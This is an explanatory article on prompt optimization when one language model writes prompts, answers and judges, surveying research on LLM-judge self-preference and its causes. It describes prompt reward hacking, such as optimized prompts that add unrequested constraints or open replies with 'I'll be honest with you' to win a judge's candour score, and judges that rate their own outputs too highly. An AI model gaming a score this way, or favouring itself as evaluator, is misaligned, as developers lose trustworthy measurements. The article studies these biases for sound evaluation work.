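# Can the score be trusted when a language model optimizes prompts for itself?

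## What are the optimizer, the responder and the judge, and which of them can share weights?

Prompt optimization is an automatic search for better instructions for a language model whose weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and most people who use a commercial model cannot change them. Anyone can rewrite the instructions, or prompt, because they are only text, but doing so by hand is slow. The work may also need repeating. According to *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for the open-source programming library DSPy, wording that works today can stop working when the provider updates the model. Optimization software uses a language model for the rewriting too, tries each new version on sample inputs, and keeps whatever scores best.

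The *responder* is the model whose prompt is being revised and whose answers are scored. The *optimizer* reads the results and writes new candidate prompts. The *judge*, in setups that have one, is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process similarly, into functions that optimize, execute and evaluate. A single trained model can fill all of these roles in separate calls with different instructions, so that the roles *share weights*. A rising score in such a setup might mean that the answers have improved, but it might also mean that the search has drifted towards answers that this particular model happens to rate highly.

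### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be candid but kind. The starting point is a one-line system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives ahead of any user's message: "Be honest with users, and be kind." The developer also collects some test messages. In one, a user pastes in a short story with a flat ending and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. In another, a user plans to put her savings into a café on a street where two cafés have just closed. A round then goes like this:

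1. The responder answers a batch of these messages under the current prompt.
2. A program, a trained scoring model or a judge scores the answers.
3. The optimizer receives the prompt, the answers, the scores and any written comments, for instance that the reply about the story praised the dialogue and never mentioned the ending.
4. The optimizer writes a new prompt, perhaps adding "Name the most serious weakness early, then suggest a way to fix it."
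5. The responder answers again under the new prompt. If the score has gone up, the software keeps the new prompt; if not, it drops it.

The loop repeats until the budget runs out. In the tutorial's example, the responder is GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model that writes haiku, and the optimizer is the larger GPT-5.4. The responder's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that GPT-5.4 reached with the original prompt. Over the same run, the prompt grew from a single line of instructions to a long list of rules about syllables, seasons and adjectives.

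Optimizers differ mainly in how they use criticism and which candidates they pursue. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, runs a new prompt on a larger validation set only after it has beaten its parent on a small batch; TextGrad turns written criticism of the answers into edits to the prompt. Underneath, the goal is the same. Write R(x, p) for the responder's answer to input x under prompt p, and S(x, R(x, p)) for the score of that answer. The search is for

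p* = the prompt p that maximizes the average of S(x, R(x, p)) over the inputs x.

The optimizer appears nowhere in this expression. It determines which prompts get a trial, and S determines which of them wins.

### Where the score comes from

If the task is arithmetic, step 2 is trivial. The answer to 17 × 24 is 408, and a few lines of code can compare the responder's answer with that label. Programming tasks are similar, with unit tests in place of the label. Neither check depends on a language model's opinion of the answer.

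The haiku task is harder to score than arithmetic. The metric is still code that counts lines, syllables, adjectives and articles, but a dull poem can pass every check. The candid but kind assistant is harder still to score, because there is no reference answer for what to tell the woman with the café, and two very different replies might both be good.

A developer can instead use a *reward model*, a model trained to score the quality of an answer. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used one called QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which gives separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and optimized for the helpfulness score. None of the five scores measures candour or kindness, so the developer would have to accept helpfulness as a stand-in, or collect ratings and train a new reward model.

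The remaining option is a language-model judge, which needs only criteria in plain words, such as whether the reply states the main weakness without belittling the user. The judge can score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers to the same message and name the better one. Comparison has a practical advantage because a judge may not use the number 4 consistently from one call to the next. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) selected prompts both ways from the same pool, and comparison found the better prompt in seven of eight combinations of model and task. When comparing, however, judges can favour an answer because of the position in which it appears, so Wu and colleagues shuffle the order.

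A score can combine these sources. A judge that sees the correct answer while scoring has less room for taste than a judge given only criteria. How much of the score depends on a language model's own opinion will matter later.

Any of these scores is also open to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without improving, or while harming, what the score is meant to measure. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) describe a version of it for prompts, called prompt hacking. Their benchmark used instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. One optimized prompt turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65". Others cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the original task allowed. Such edits leave a safety margin, so more answers pass, but they also add constraints nobody asked for. With the candid but kind assistant, a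 hack might be an instruction to open every reply with "I'll be honest with you". A careless judge could score those replies higher for candour even if they still don't mention the flat ending.

### Why developers let the roles share weights

Developers turn to a judge because they lack labels. Xiang and colleagues note that open-ended tasks often have no standard answers. Wu and colleagues add an industrial case, in which a company may need a decent prompt for classifying text before anyone has labelled much data.

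Cost affects which model a developer chooses as the judge. DSPy's *Optimizers*, a guide to the library's methods, warns that a single run of GEPA or of MIPROv2, another optimizer, can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls. Wu and colleagues count six calls for answers, three for judging and one for writing the new prompt in a default round of the method that Xiang and colleagues proposed. Because the optimizer is called least often, a developer can afford an expensive one but will want a cheap judge, and the cheap model already in use is the responder. Singhal and colleagues also found that, starting with GPT-4o as both optimizer and judge, upgrading the optimizer to GPT-5 improved performance by 11.5%, while upgrading the judge improved it by 6.1%. Spending more on the optimizer than on the judge makes sense if only the benchmark score matters, but it makes it more likely that one model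 will be both judge and responder.

The optimizer and the responder can also share weights because it is convenient. In January 2025, DSPy's reference page for MIPROv2 listed one configured model as the default for both writing prompts and doing the task. In August 2026, separate models for the two jobs were still optional settings in DSPy. A user who configures one model and keeps the defaults therefore uses the same weights for both roles, perhaps without noticing.

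### Five arrangements

Published experiments cover each of the combinations below. The last column lists errors that two roles could share because of the arrangement. Whether these errors occur, and how severe they are, has to be measured.

| Arrangement | Example | Errors that two roles could have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer and responder share weights; the score comes from outside | Zhao and colleagues: GPT-4.1 in both roles, with a reward model scoring | The optimizer may overlook faults that it would also commit as responder, so some good prompts never get a trial. The score does not inherit the oversight. |
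| Judge and responder share weights | Xiang and colleagues, main runs: GPT-4o mini in both roles, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as optimizer | A false belief that spoils an answer can also make it look right to the judge. The judge may favour the responder's habitual style. |
| Judge and optimizer share weights | Singhal and colleagues: GPT-5 in both roles, with GPT-4o as responder | One misreading of the criteria, such as taking "kind" to mean "full of praise", can shape both the new prompt and the verdict on its answers. |
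| All three share weights | Xiang and colleagues, one comparison run: GPT-4o mini throughout | All of the above, with no other model in the loop to disagree. |
| All three differ | Xiang and colleagues, open-ended writing tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet optimizes, Llama 3 8B responds, GPT-4o mini judges | None through shared weights. Mistakes common to most language models remain, for example from overlapping training text. |

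Taken literally, the worry about a model that optimizes prompts for itself describes the top row, and there the shared weights cannot touch the score. If GPT-4.1 writes an arithmetic prompt for GPT-4.1 and a program checks for 408, the program returns the same mark whoever wrote the prompt. Sharing can still affect the search. The optimizer might phrase instructions in a way that the responder follows easily, or it might miss the reason an answer failed. Either way S stays as it was. (It may be a poor S. A reward model that overrates long answers will do so for any optimizer.)

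The score is at risk only if the same model also produces it. If GPT-4.1 also judges the candid but kind replies, the setup moves from the top row to the fourth. Only the judge has changed, so a developer who worries about the score should ask what the judge shares with the optimizer and responder before asking which model writes the prompts.

### Same weights, same family, same conversation

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are both OpenAI models, so the judge and the responder in the third row belong to the *same family*, meaning their training is related but their weights differ. Some evidence suggests that judges favor models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers judges that handle images as well as text. When judges built on Alibaba's Qwen line were paired with other models from that group, nine of the 12 pairings showed a positive preference. This is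 weak evidence, since nine or more positives would turn up about 7% of the time if each sign were a coin toss.

Two roles have *shared context* when they read the same conversation, whether or not they share weights. Suppose the developer asks the assistant, in the chat where it has just reviewed the short story, to rate its own reply for candour. The judge then sees the system prompt and all the earlier turns, including any reasons the reply gave for going easy on the ending. A fresh call to the same model with only the user's message and the reply uses the same weights but shares much less context. A developer can also paste the whole conversation, system prompt included, into a judge from another company. That judge shares no weights with the assistant, but a system prompt that describes the assistant's replies as scrupulously honest could still sway it. Singhal and colleagues guard against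 this by showing the judge the outputs of both prompts but not the prompts themselves.

*Perplexity* puts a number on part of the difference. It measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

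perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)), for a text of N tokens.

Lower perplexity means a text is more familiar to the model, which matters here because a judge could score familiar wording higher even when it is no better. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Identical weights with identical context give the same text the same perplexity, apart from rounding. A related model will give a different value, and so will the same model when the context changes, for example when the judge sees a reply without the system prompt used to produce it.

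### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above what their quality warrants. The last part of the definition carries most of the difficulty, since a strong model that usually picks its own answers may simply be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two with a subtraction. Let SP be the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when it compares that answer with another model's. Let Acc be the share of cases in which its own answer really is the better one, according to some trusted source. Then

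Bias = SP − Acc.

If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time, but they are better only 60% of the time according to a trusted source, its bias is 0.10. For arithmetic, the trusted source is the answer key. For replies meant to be candid but kind, it would have to be people, who may disagree with each other.

The subtraction does not separate bias from incompetence. A judge that cannot tell the answers apart in effect picks at random, so its SP is 0.5. If its own answers deserve to win only 30% of the time, the formula gives a bias of 0.20, even though the judge favours neither side. The definition also compares the judge's answer with another model's, whereas in a prompt-optimization loop both answers normally come from the responder, under two different prompts.

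Judges can also be biased against their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports results for 20 models on its own measure of bias. Eight favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down, and three were near zero. The values ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer lets the responder judge itself, the scores may therefore be too generous or too harsh, depending on the model.

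## How strongly do language-model judges favour their own outputs?

People have suspected language-model judges of favouring their own outputs almost since they began using them. According to *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, reported that model judges agreed well with people but were biased towards answers in a particular position, long answers and their own answers. The last bias, which became known as self-enhancement, was hard to interpret because open-ended questions have no answer key.

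### When the judge's own answer is better

Take 100 pairs from the previous section's example, in which a judge picks its own answer 70 times although it is better only 60 times. Very different judges can produce that excess of ten:

| | Picks its own answer when it is better (60 pairs) | Picks its own answer when it is worse (40 pairs) | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 10 | 10 |
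| Judge B | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge C | 42 | 28 | 46 |

Judge A errs only in its own favour. Judge C picks its own answer 70% of the time whether or not it is the better one, and gets almost half of the verdicts wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* splits the excess into two parts to make this visible:

bias = unearned credit − unrecognized merit.

Unearned credit is the share of all pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and unrecognized merit is the share in which the judge wrongly rejects its own answer. Bias is unearned credit minus unrecognized merit, which for Judge B is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. A judge that often makes both errors can have a bias near zero because the errors offset each other.

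### Subtracting a reference judgment

For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority view of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the trusted source. Its measure is the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge.

The derivation starts by assuming that the score a judge gives an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bias. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's own answer and the other model's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap into a probability. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where a neutral judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), and

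DBG score = the average over all questions of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

This is the same subtraction as before, with the panel as the trusted source. Because σ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, a given bias has the most effect when the two answers are close in quality. With b = 0.5, two equally good answers yield a score of 12 points, but if the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias yields less than 2 points. A DBG score therefore depends on the opponent as well as the judge. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored only 0.6 points against Llama 3.1 70B, but the panel already preferred its answers 92.4% of the time, which left little room for inflation.

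The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged the two models' answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen rated its own answers slightly too low. Without the panel, the comparison would be with Llama's figure for Qwen, 50.0%, which would suggest mild favouritism.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found the highest DBG scores among small models. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (0.5B) scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. They also found that post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, did not make the bias worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 25.6 points before post-training to 0.2 after it.

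How far to trust such figures depends on the panel. To check it, human annotators compared two Llama models' answers to 100 instructions. They preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. But people and panel agreed on only 74% of individual items, and raters with those overall rates would agree on about 54% by chance. The panel is reliable enough to show that 41.7 is far from zero, but not to support much of a conclusion about 2.1.

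### Justified and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers instead of a panel. The tasks came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks with unit tests). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines, ranging from 3B to 72B parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each comparison was run with the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

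The two central measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. Justified self-preference (the paper's term is "legitimate") is the share of a judge's votes for itself in which its answer was correct. Harmful self-preference is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge in which it still voted for itself. For Judge B in the table, the first is 55/70, or 79%, and the second is 15/40, or 38%.

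Strong models scored high on both measures. On MATH500, about 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were justified, but when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because the model is seldom wrong. For example, a model might be right in 95 of 100 pairs and wrong in 5, and vote for itself in all of the 95 and in 4 of the 5. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself, or 96%, would be justified, even though it voted for itself in 80% of the pairs where it was wrong.

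The second figure matters more for prompt optimization, though the first might reassure someone ranking models on a leaderboard. A new prompt is meant to fix the answers that the responder currently gets wrong, and such a judge is least reliable on those answers.

Across the eleven judges, accuracy at solving the tasks correlated with accuracy at judging them, at between 0.71 and 0.90. This makes the harmful rate harder to interpret, because when a question is too hard for a model to solve, the model is also likely to judge answers to it badly, no matter who wrote them.

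### Comparing answers that deserve to lose

A student who cannot solve a problem will also struggle to mark it. If such a student gives full marks to their own wrong solution, the natural test is whether they would give full marks to a classmate's wrong solution too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* turns this into a control, the *evaluator-quality baseline*:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's answer.
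2. Record the probability with which the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Find another model's answer to the same question that also loses to that opponent's answer.
4. Let the judge compare this substitute with the opponent's answer, and record the probability of a vote for the substitute.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over questions.

In the second comparison, the question is just as hard, but neither answer is the judge's own. Judge B wrongly picked its own answer in 15 of 40 pairs. Authorship explains only 2.5 percentage points of that rate if the judge also picked the substitutes in 14 of 40 pairs, but 27.5 points if it picked them in 4 of 40.

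The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues. The table gives results for the eleven judges on two of the tasks. "Raw" is the average probability that a judge gave to its own losing answers, in per cent. "Excess" is what remains after subtracting the figure for the substitutes, in percentage points, with the number of cases in brackets. An asterisk marks an excess that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

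| Judge | MATH500, raw | MATH500, excess | MMLU, raw | MMLU, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1 | −1.5 (71) | 53.9 | 2.8* (173) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 9.4 (29) | 52.8 | 10.3* (111) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 | −2.8 (28) | 60.0 | 12.9* (70) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1 | 12.4* (24) | 67.6 | 17.1* (66) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 20.0* (20) | 62.0 | 19.3* (50) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6 | −5.1 (144) | 18.7 | −12.6 (210) |
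| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | −4.7 (129) | 35.5 | 0.3 (145) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3 | −2.1 (73) | 46.8 | 7.3* (109) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | −3.8 (50) | 65.4 | 23.3* (58) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.8 | −1.6 (106) | 33.9 | −5.9 (119) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 | 1.4 (99) | 43.2 | 0.9 (123) |

On MATH500, the correction removed 99% of the raw figure on average, and only two of eleven judges kept a significant excess, compared with seven on MMLU. A stricter threshold that allows for eleven tests per task would leave one judge on MATH500 and five on MMLU. The average excess on MATH500 "nearly vanishes", but Qwen2.5 72B still has an excess of 20 points, as large as on MMLU. Other judges' negative values cancel it in the average.

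Sample size may account for part of the contrast, since the larger Qwen judges had fewer than 30 cases each on MATH500, but it cannot explain the change in Llama 3.3 70B, which went from −3.8 to 23.3 with about the same number of cases. The paper speculates that post-training gives each model a persuasive style that affects both its MMLU answers and its preferences as a judge. The tasks themselves might also contribute. A judge can work through a mathematical solution and find the faulty step, but a paragraph defending the wrong date for a treaty may contain no step to check. The judge then has only its own belief and the quality of the prose to go on.

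A simpler explanation would be that a judge favours whichever answer it rates as correct, regardless of who wrote it. For example, it may prefer its own answer B to another model's wrong answer C because it rates B as correct. When the researchers restricted the substitutes to answers with the same mistake as the judge's own, the overall findings held, though less precisely. Even on the programming tasks, which can be checked with unit tests, seven of eleven judges again kept a significant excess, although none exceeded about 10 points.

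The control also changes how self-preference appears to vary with model size. The researchers reused the AlpacaEval data from Chen, Wang and colleagues, so the same judges appear in both studies. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had a DBG score of 41.7, assigned its own losing answers a probability of 49.8% and the substitutes about 50%, which is close to random guessing. The 14B and 32B versions were far better judges and assigned their own losing answers much lower probabilities, but these were still 9 and 12 points higher than the probabilities they assigned to the substitutes. In this model line, the small judges are mostly inaccurate, and the larger ones show the real preference. The advice in *Beyond the Surface* to use larger judges still makes sense for accuracy, but it does not follow that larger judges are more impartial.

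Substitutes are an imperfect match, since the method ensures only that both answers lose to the same opponent, and one may lose more narrowly. This could affect the oddest result in the paper, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging news summaries, gave their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less than the substitutes. Some of GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better. The headline figure, that only about 10% of measured self-preference remains after the control, combines strongly negative and strongly positive cases, so a developer can learn little from it about any particular judge.

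### Checklists

Most of the judges discussed so far are models from 2024 that chose between two answers. Developers increasingly grade with a *rubric*, a list of narrow yes-or-no criteria, which should leave less room for a judge's preferences. For the candid but kind assistant, one criterion might be whether the reply mentions the story's flat ending.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in twelve models that each wrote and judged answers. They counted how often each judge passed a criterion that an answer failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated model families. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. Leniency alone does not produce a high ratio, because it raises both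 rates.

On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two differed from it statistically significantly. Ratios varied much more on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the judge had to predict whether a program would pass each of its unit tests. They ranged from 0.83 for Qwen3 235B to 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, more than any other judge, so its ratio describes how its few mistakes were distributed.

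GPT-5 seems to have a preference for its own programs that difficulty does not explain. Programs by a strong model tend to fail in subtle ways, so GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them right and recomputed the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15. Difficulty explained more for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whose ratio was 6.0 overall but 1.1 among the hardest programs, although it rose again among easier ones. This control is coarser than matching answers question by question.

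The third test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, some of them subjective. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges from different model families. GPT-5 rated itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, but six other open-weight judges also overrated it, by 3 to 5 points, and it underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. Weak judges are poor at telling good answers from bad ones, so a weak model that judges itself gives itself too high a score. GPT-5's smaller overrating of itself is harder to attribute to weak judging, which would have lowered its score.

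Judges also overrated their own outputs more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and more on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit. Criteria about following instructions produced comparatively little bias. The candid but kind assistant is mostly about tone and tact, which are among the criteria more prone to this bias.

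### Judges from the same family

A developer who avoids using the responder as judge may still pick a model from the same family. The evidence on family preference in the previous section was weak. Awuni and colleagues provide better evidence, with 9,312 judgments by four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge evaluated its own answers, and every family judged every pairing in both orders.

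The obvious measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others, but it had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of each family's answers. Qwen, which wrote the best answers, looked strongly biased, at 16 points, while Yi, which wrote the worst, did not look biased at all.

The corrected measure keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, close to an even split, but the other three judges gave the same answers only 42.1%, so Yi's family preference is 7.6 points. Qwen's is also 7.6 points, with 62.0% from its own judge and 54.4% from the others. Gemma had the largest preference at 8.4 points and Llama the smallest at 3.4. Because the judges could all make the same errors about quality, the researchers also had two people label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers.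 Adjusting for the human labels did not reduce the effect.

These lifts may be too low. Judges reversed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 79%. The analysis counts a reversed verdict as a tie, which cancels any preference for the first position but also erases any family preference the judge had on that pair.

### Medical answers

The most recent measurements come from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that developers would choose today. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a clinical information platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, seeing them in random order and without model names.

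Their main measure also keeps the answer fixed. It takes the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight judges placed their own answers closer to the top than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94, and Qwen3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

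Counting how often each judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's would order the judges differently. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, at about 2.0 on average. Its gap was 0.97. Qwen3.8 27B ranked itself above a competitor only 18.8% of the time, yet it still ranked itself slightly higher than the other judges did.

Weak judging could produce that last result without any favouritism. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, so a model whose answers belong near seventh place would appear to promote itself. The same randomness would make Opus appear to demote itself and would hardly affect Sol. The large positive gaps among the stronger models are therefore the more convincing result, but they show only that a model ranks its own answers higher than its peers rank them. Physicians have not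 finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows how often Sol was wrong. The comparison group also includes the other model from the same developer, which could make the gaps too small if models from the same developer favour each other.

When every answer carried its model's name, the judges' preference for their own outputs shrank slightly, with the average gap falling by 0.09 positions. The judges respond mostly to something in the text itself, which the next section discusses.

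### Variation by model, task and format

A ratio of 20, a lift of 7.6 points and a gap of 1.22 positions are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Comparisons within a study are more useful, and they show that a bias measured on one task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 2.94 positions on single medical questions but 0.89 on simulated consultations with patients. The average gap varied much less across medical specialties, from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in the previous section's 20-model comparison, but on LiveCodeBench it had a ratio of 1.78 in its own favour. On IFEval its ratio was 0.98, about what an impartial judge would have.

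Measured self-preference can depend as much on the format of the verdict as on the task. In the medical study, each judge gave scores from 0 to 5 and a ranking in the same response. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A developer who looked only at the raw scores would have wrongly concluded that Terra was biased against its own answers, when it may score all answers strictly.

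Seeing answers side by side may bring out a judge's self-preference more than vague criteria do. Using the same IFEval criteria throughout, Pombal and colleagues found considerably more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they graded each answer separately. A checklist did no better than a single overall score. Ansari and colleagues kept the side-by-side format but removed the criteria on a sample of 100 questions. The average gap was 1.26 positions, almost the same as with the criteria. Neither study varied both the format and the criteria at once.

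## Why do judges favour text from their own weights?

The judges in the medical study mostly favoured something in the text itself, which text from related models also had. When Ansari and colleagues extended their measure to both models from a judge's developer, the judge still ranked those models' answers higher than outside judges did, by about the same amount as before.

Researchers have proposed four causes, and several could operate at once. The judge may find the text familiar, recognize it as its own, rely on a label naming the author, or make the same mistakes as the author. Which causes operate matters for prompt optimization, because both answers in a comparison normally come from the responder. A cause that makes a judge favour its own text over another model's won't necessarily make it favour one of its own answers over another.

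### Familiarity

A model writes by choosing tokens it assigns a high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity to it. A judge that rewards low perplexity would therefore favour its own answers even without information about who wrote them. It should also favour another model's answer if its perplexity is just as low.

Two papers report that language-model judges favour text to which a language model assigns high probability. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated probable sentences and underrated improbable ones, compared with human raters. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports the same tendency in GPT-4's ratings of summaries, using perplexities computed with GPT-3. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings when the source article had high perplexity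 (low probability), but experts did not. The summarizer did not write the article, so perplexity may partly reflect the difficulty of the material as well as the wording of the summary.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, connected this taste to self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared responses from two models, and let eight of the models judge the same pairs. Their metric is

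Bias = P(judge picks its own response, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other response, given that people preferred that one).

GPT-4 had the highest bias. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its response (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.5% of the pairs in which they preferred the other one (118 of 278). The difference is 0.520. A judge that picks at random scores zero on this metric, because it agrees with people half the time in both groups. This is an improvement on the simple subtraction in the first section, which can make random picking look like bias. The metric still doesn't account for how strongly people preferred one response over the other. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs, so many of the remaining pairs may have been close, and an impartial judge would also disagree with people more often on close pairs.

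To test the role of familiarity, the researchers computed each response's perplexity for the judge and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first response. Four of the six judges in this test were more sensitive to perplexity than people were, as were several Llama models in a follow-up. For four of the six judges, win rates at a given perplexity difference were similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own response, so authorship had little effect beyond that of perplexity.

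The test left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. One of the remaining judges, Oasst-pythia 12B, also fits the explanation poorly. It reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did, and its own responses had lower perplexity on average, yet its bias score was slightly negative, so some other tendency must have outweighed familiarity. The study is also observational, so the judges could be rewarding other ways in which low-perplexity answers may differ, such as length, topic or fluency.

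*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supports the first step of the argument, that a model's own text is especially predictable to it. The paper measured entropy, which is related to perplexity and describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Each of five models had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, where it reached 0.4 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among a third fewer equally likely tokens. This would fit the previous section's finding that larger Qwen judges have more real self-preference, but the models in this experiment did not judge any text.

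### Self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. Recognition here means only the ability to tell one's own outputs from other text, and doesn't imply that the model has a concept of itself. If this is right, making a model better at recognizing its own text should also increase its self-preference.

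GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and said in one call which it had written and in another which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the versions, models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more, and the relationship was roughly linear.

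They also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these fell on the same line. The link is therefore unlikely to be specific to recognition training, but the researchers described their results as evidence for a causal link, not proof. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it when the question changes, because both questions showed the same kind of pair and asked for "1" or "2".

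St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, repeated the training with three newer models. The training raised the rate at which the models preferred their own text by a median of 25 percentage points when they compared two answers, but by only 7 points when they assessed one answer at a time. The difference fits the alternative, although the smaller scale of single-answer results may also contribute. Recognition training could also raise a judge's ranking of its own answers on AlpacaEval, where the judge ranks many models' outputs, so the effect is not limited to choosing between two texts.

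Training shows what a model can learn, but developers mostly use judges that haven't been trained to recognize their own writing, and the evidence on those judges is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test by Davidson and colleagues in which models claimed as their own whichever answer they considered best, regardless of who wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models texts written by all ten. According to St. Amand and colleagues, those models credited the texts disproportionately to well-known model families, whatever the true source.

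The test format and the ability of the model that wrote the other text explain much of the disagreement. Across more than 20 model configurations, St. Amand and colleagues found that models recognised their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but scored below chance when it came from a stronger one. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, whereas a score below chance would make sense if the model claims the better text as its own. When models compared two texts, their answers to "which is yours?" and "which is better?" were also closely correlated, with one explaining 61 to 89% of the variation in the other.

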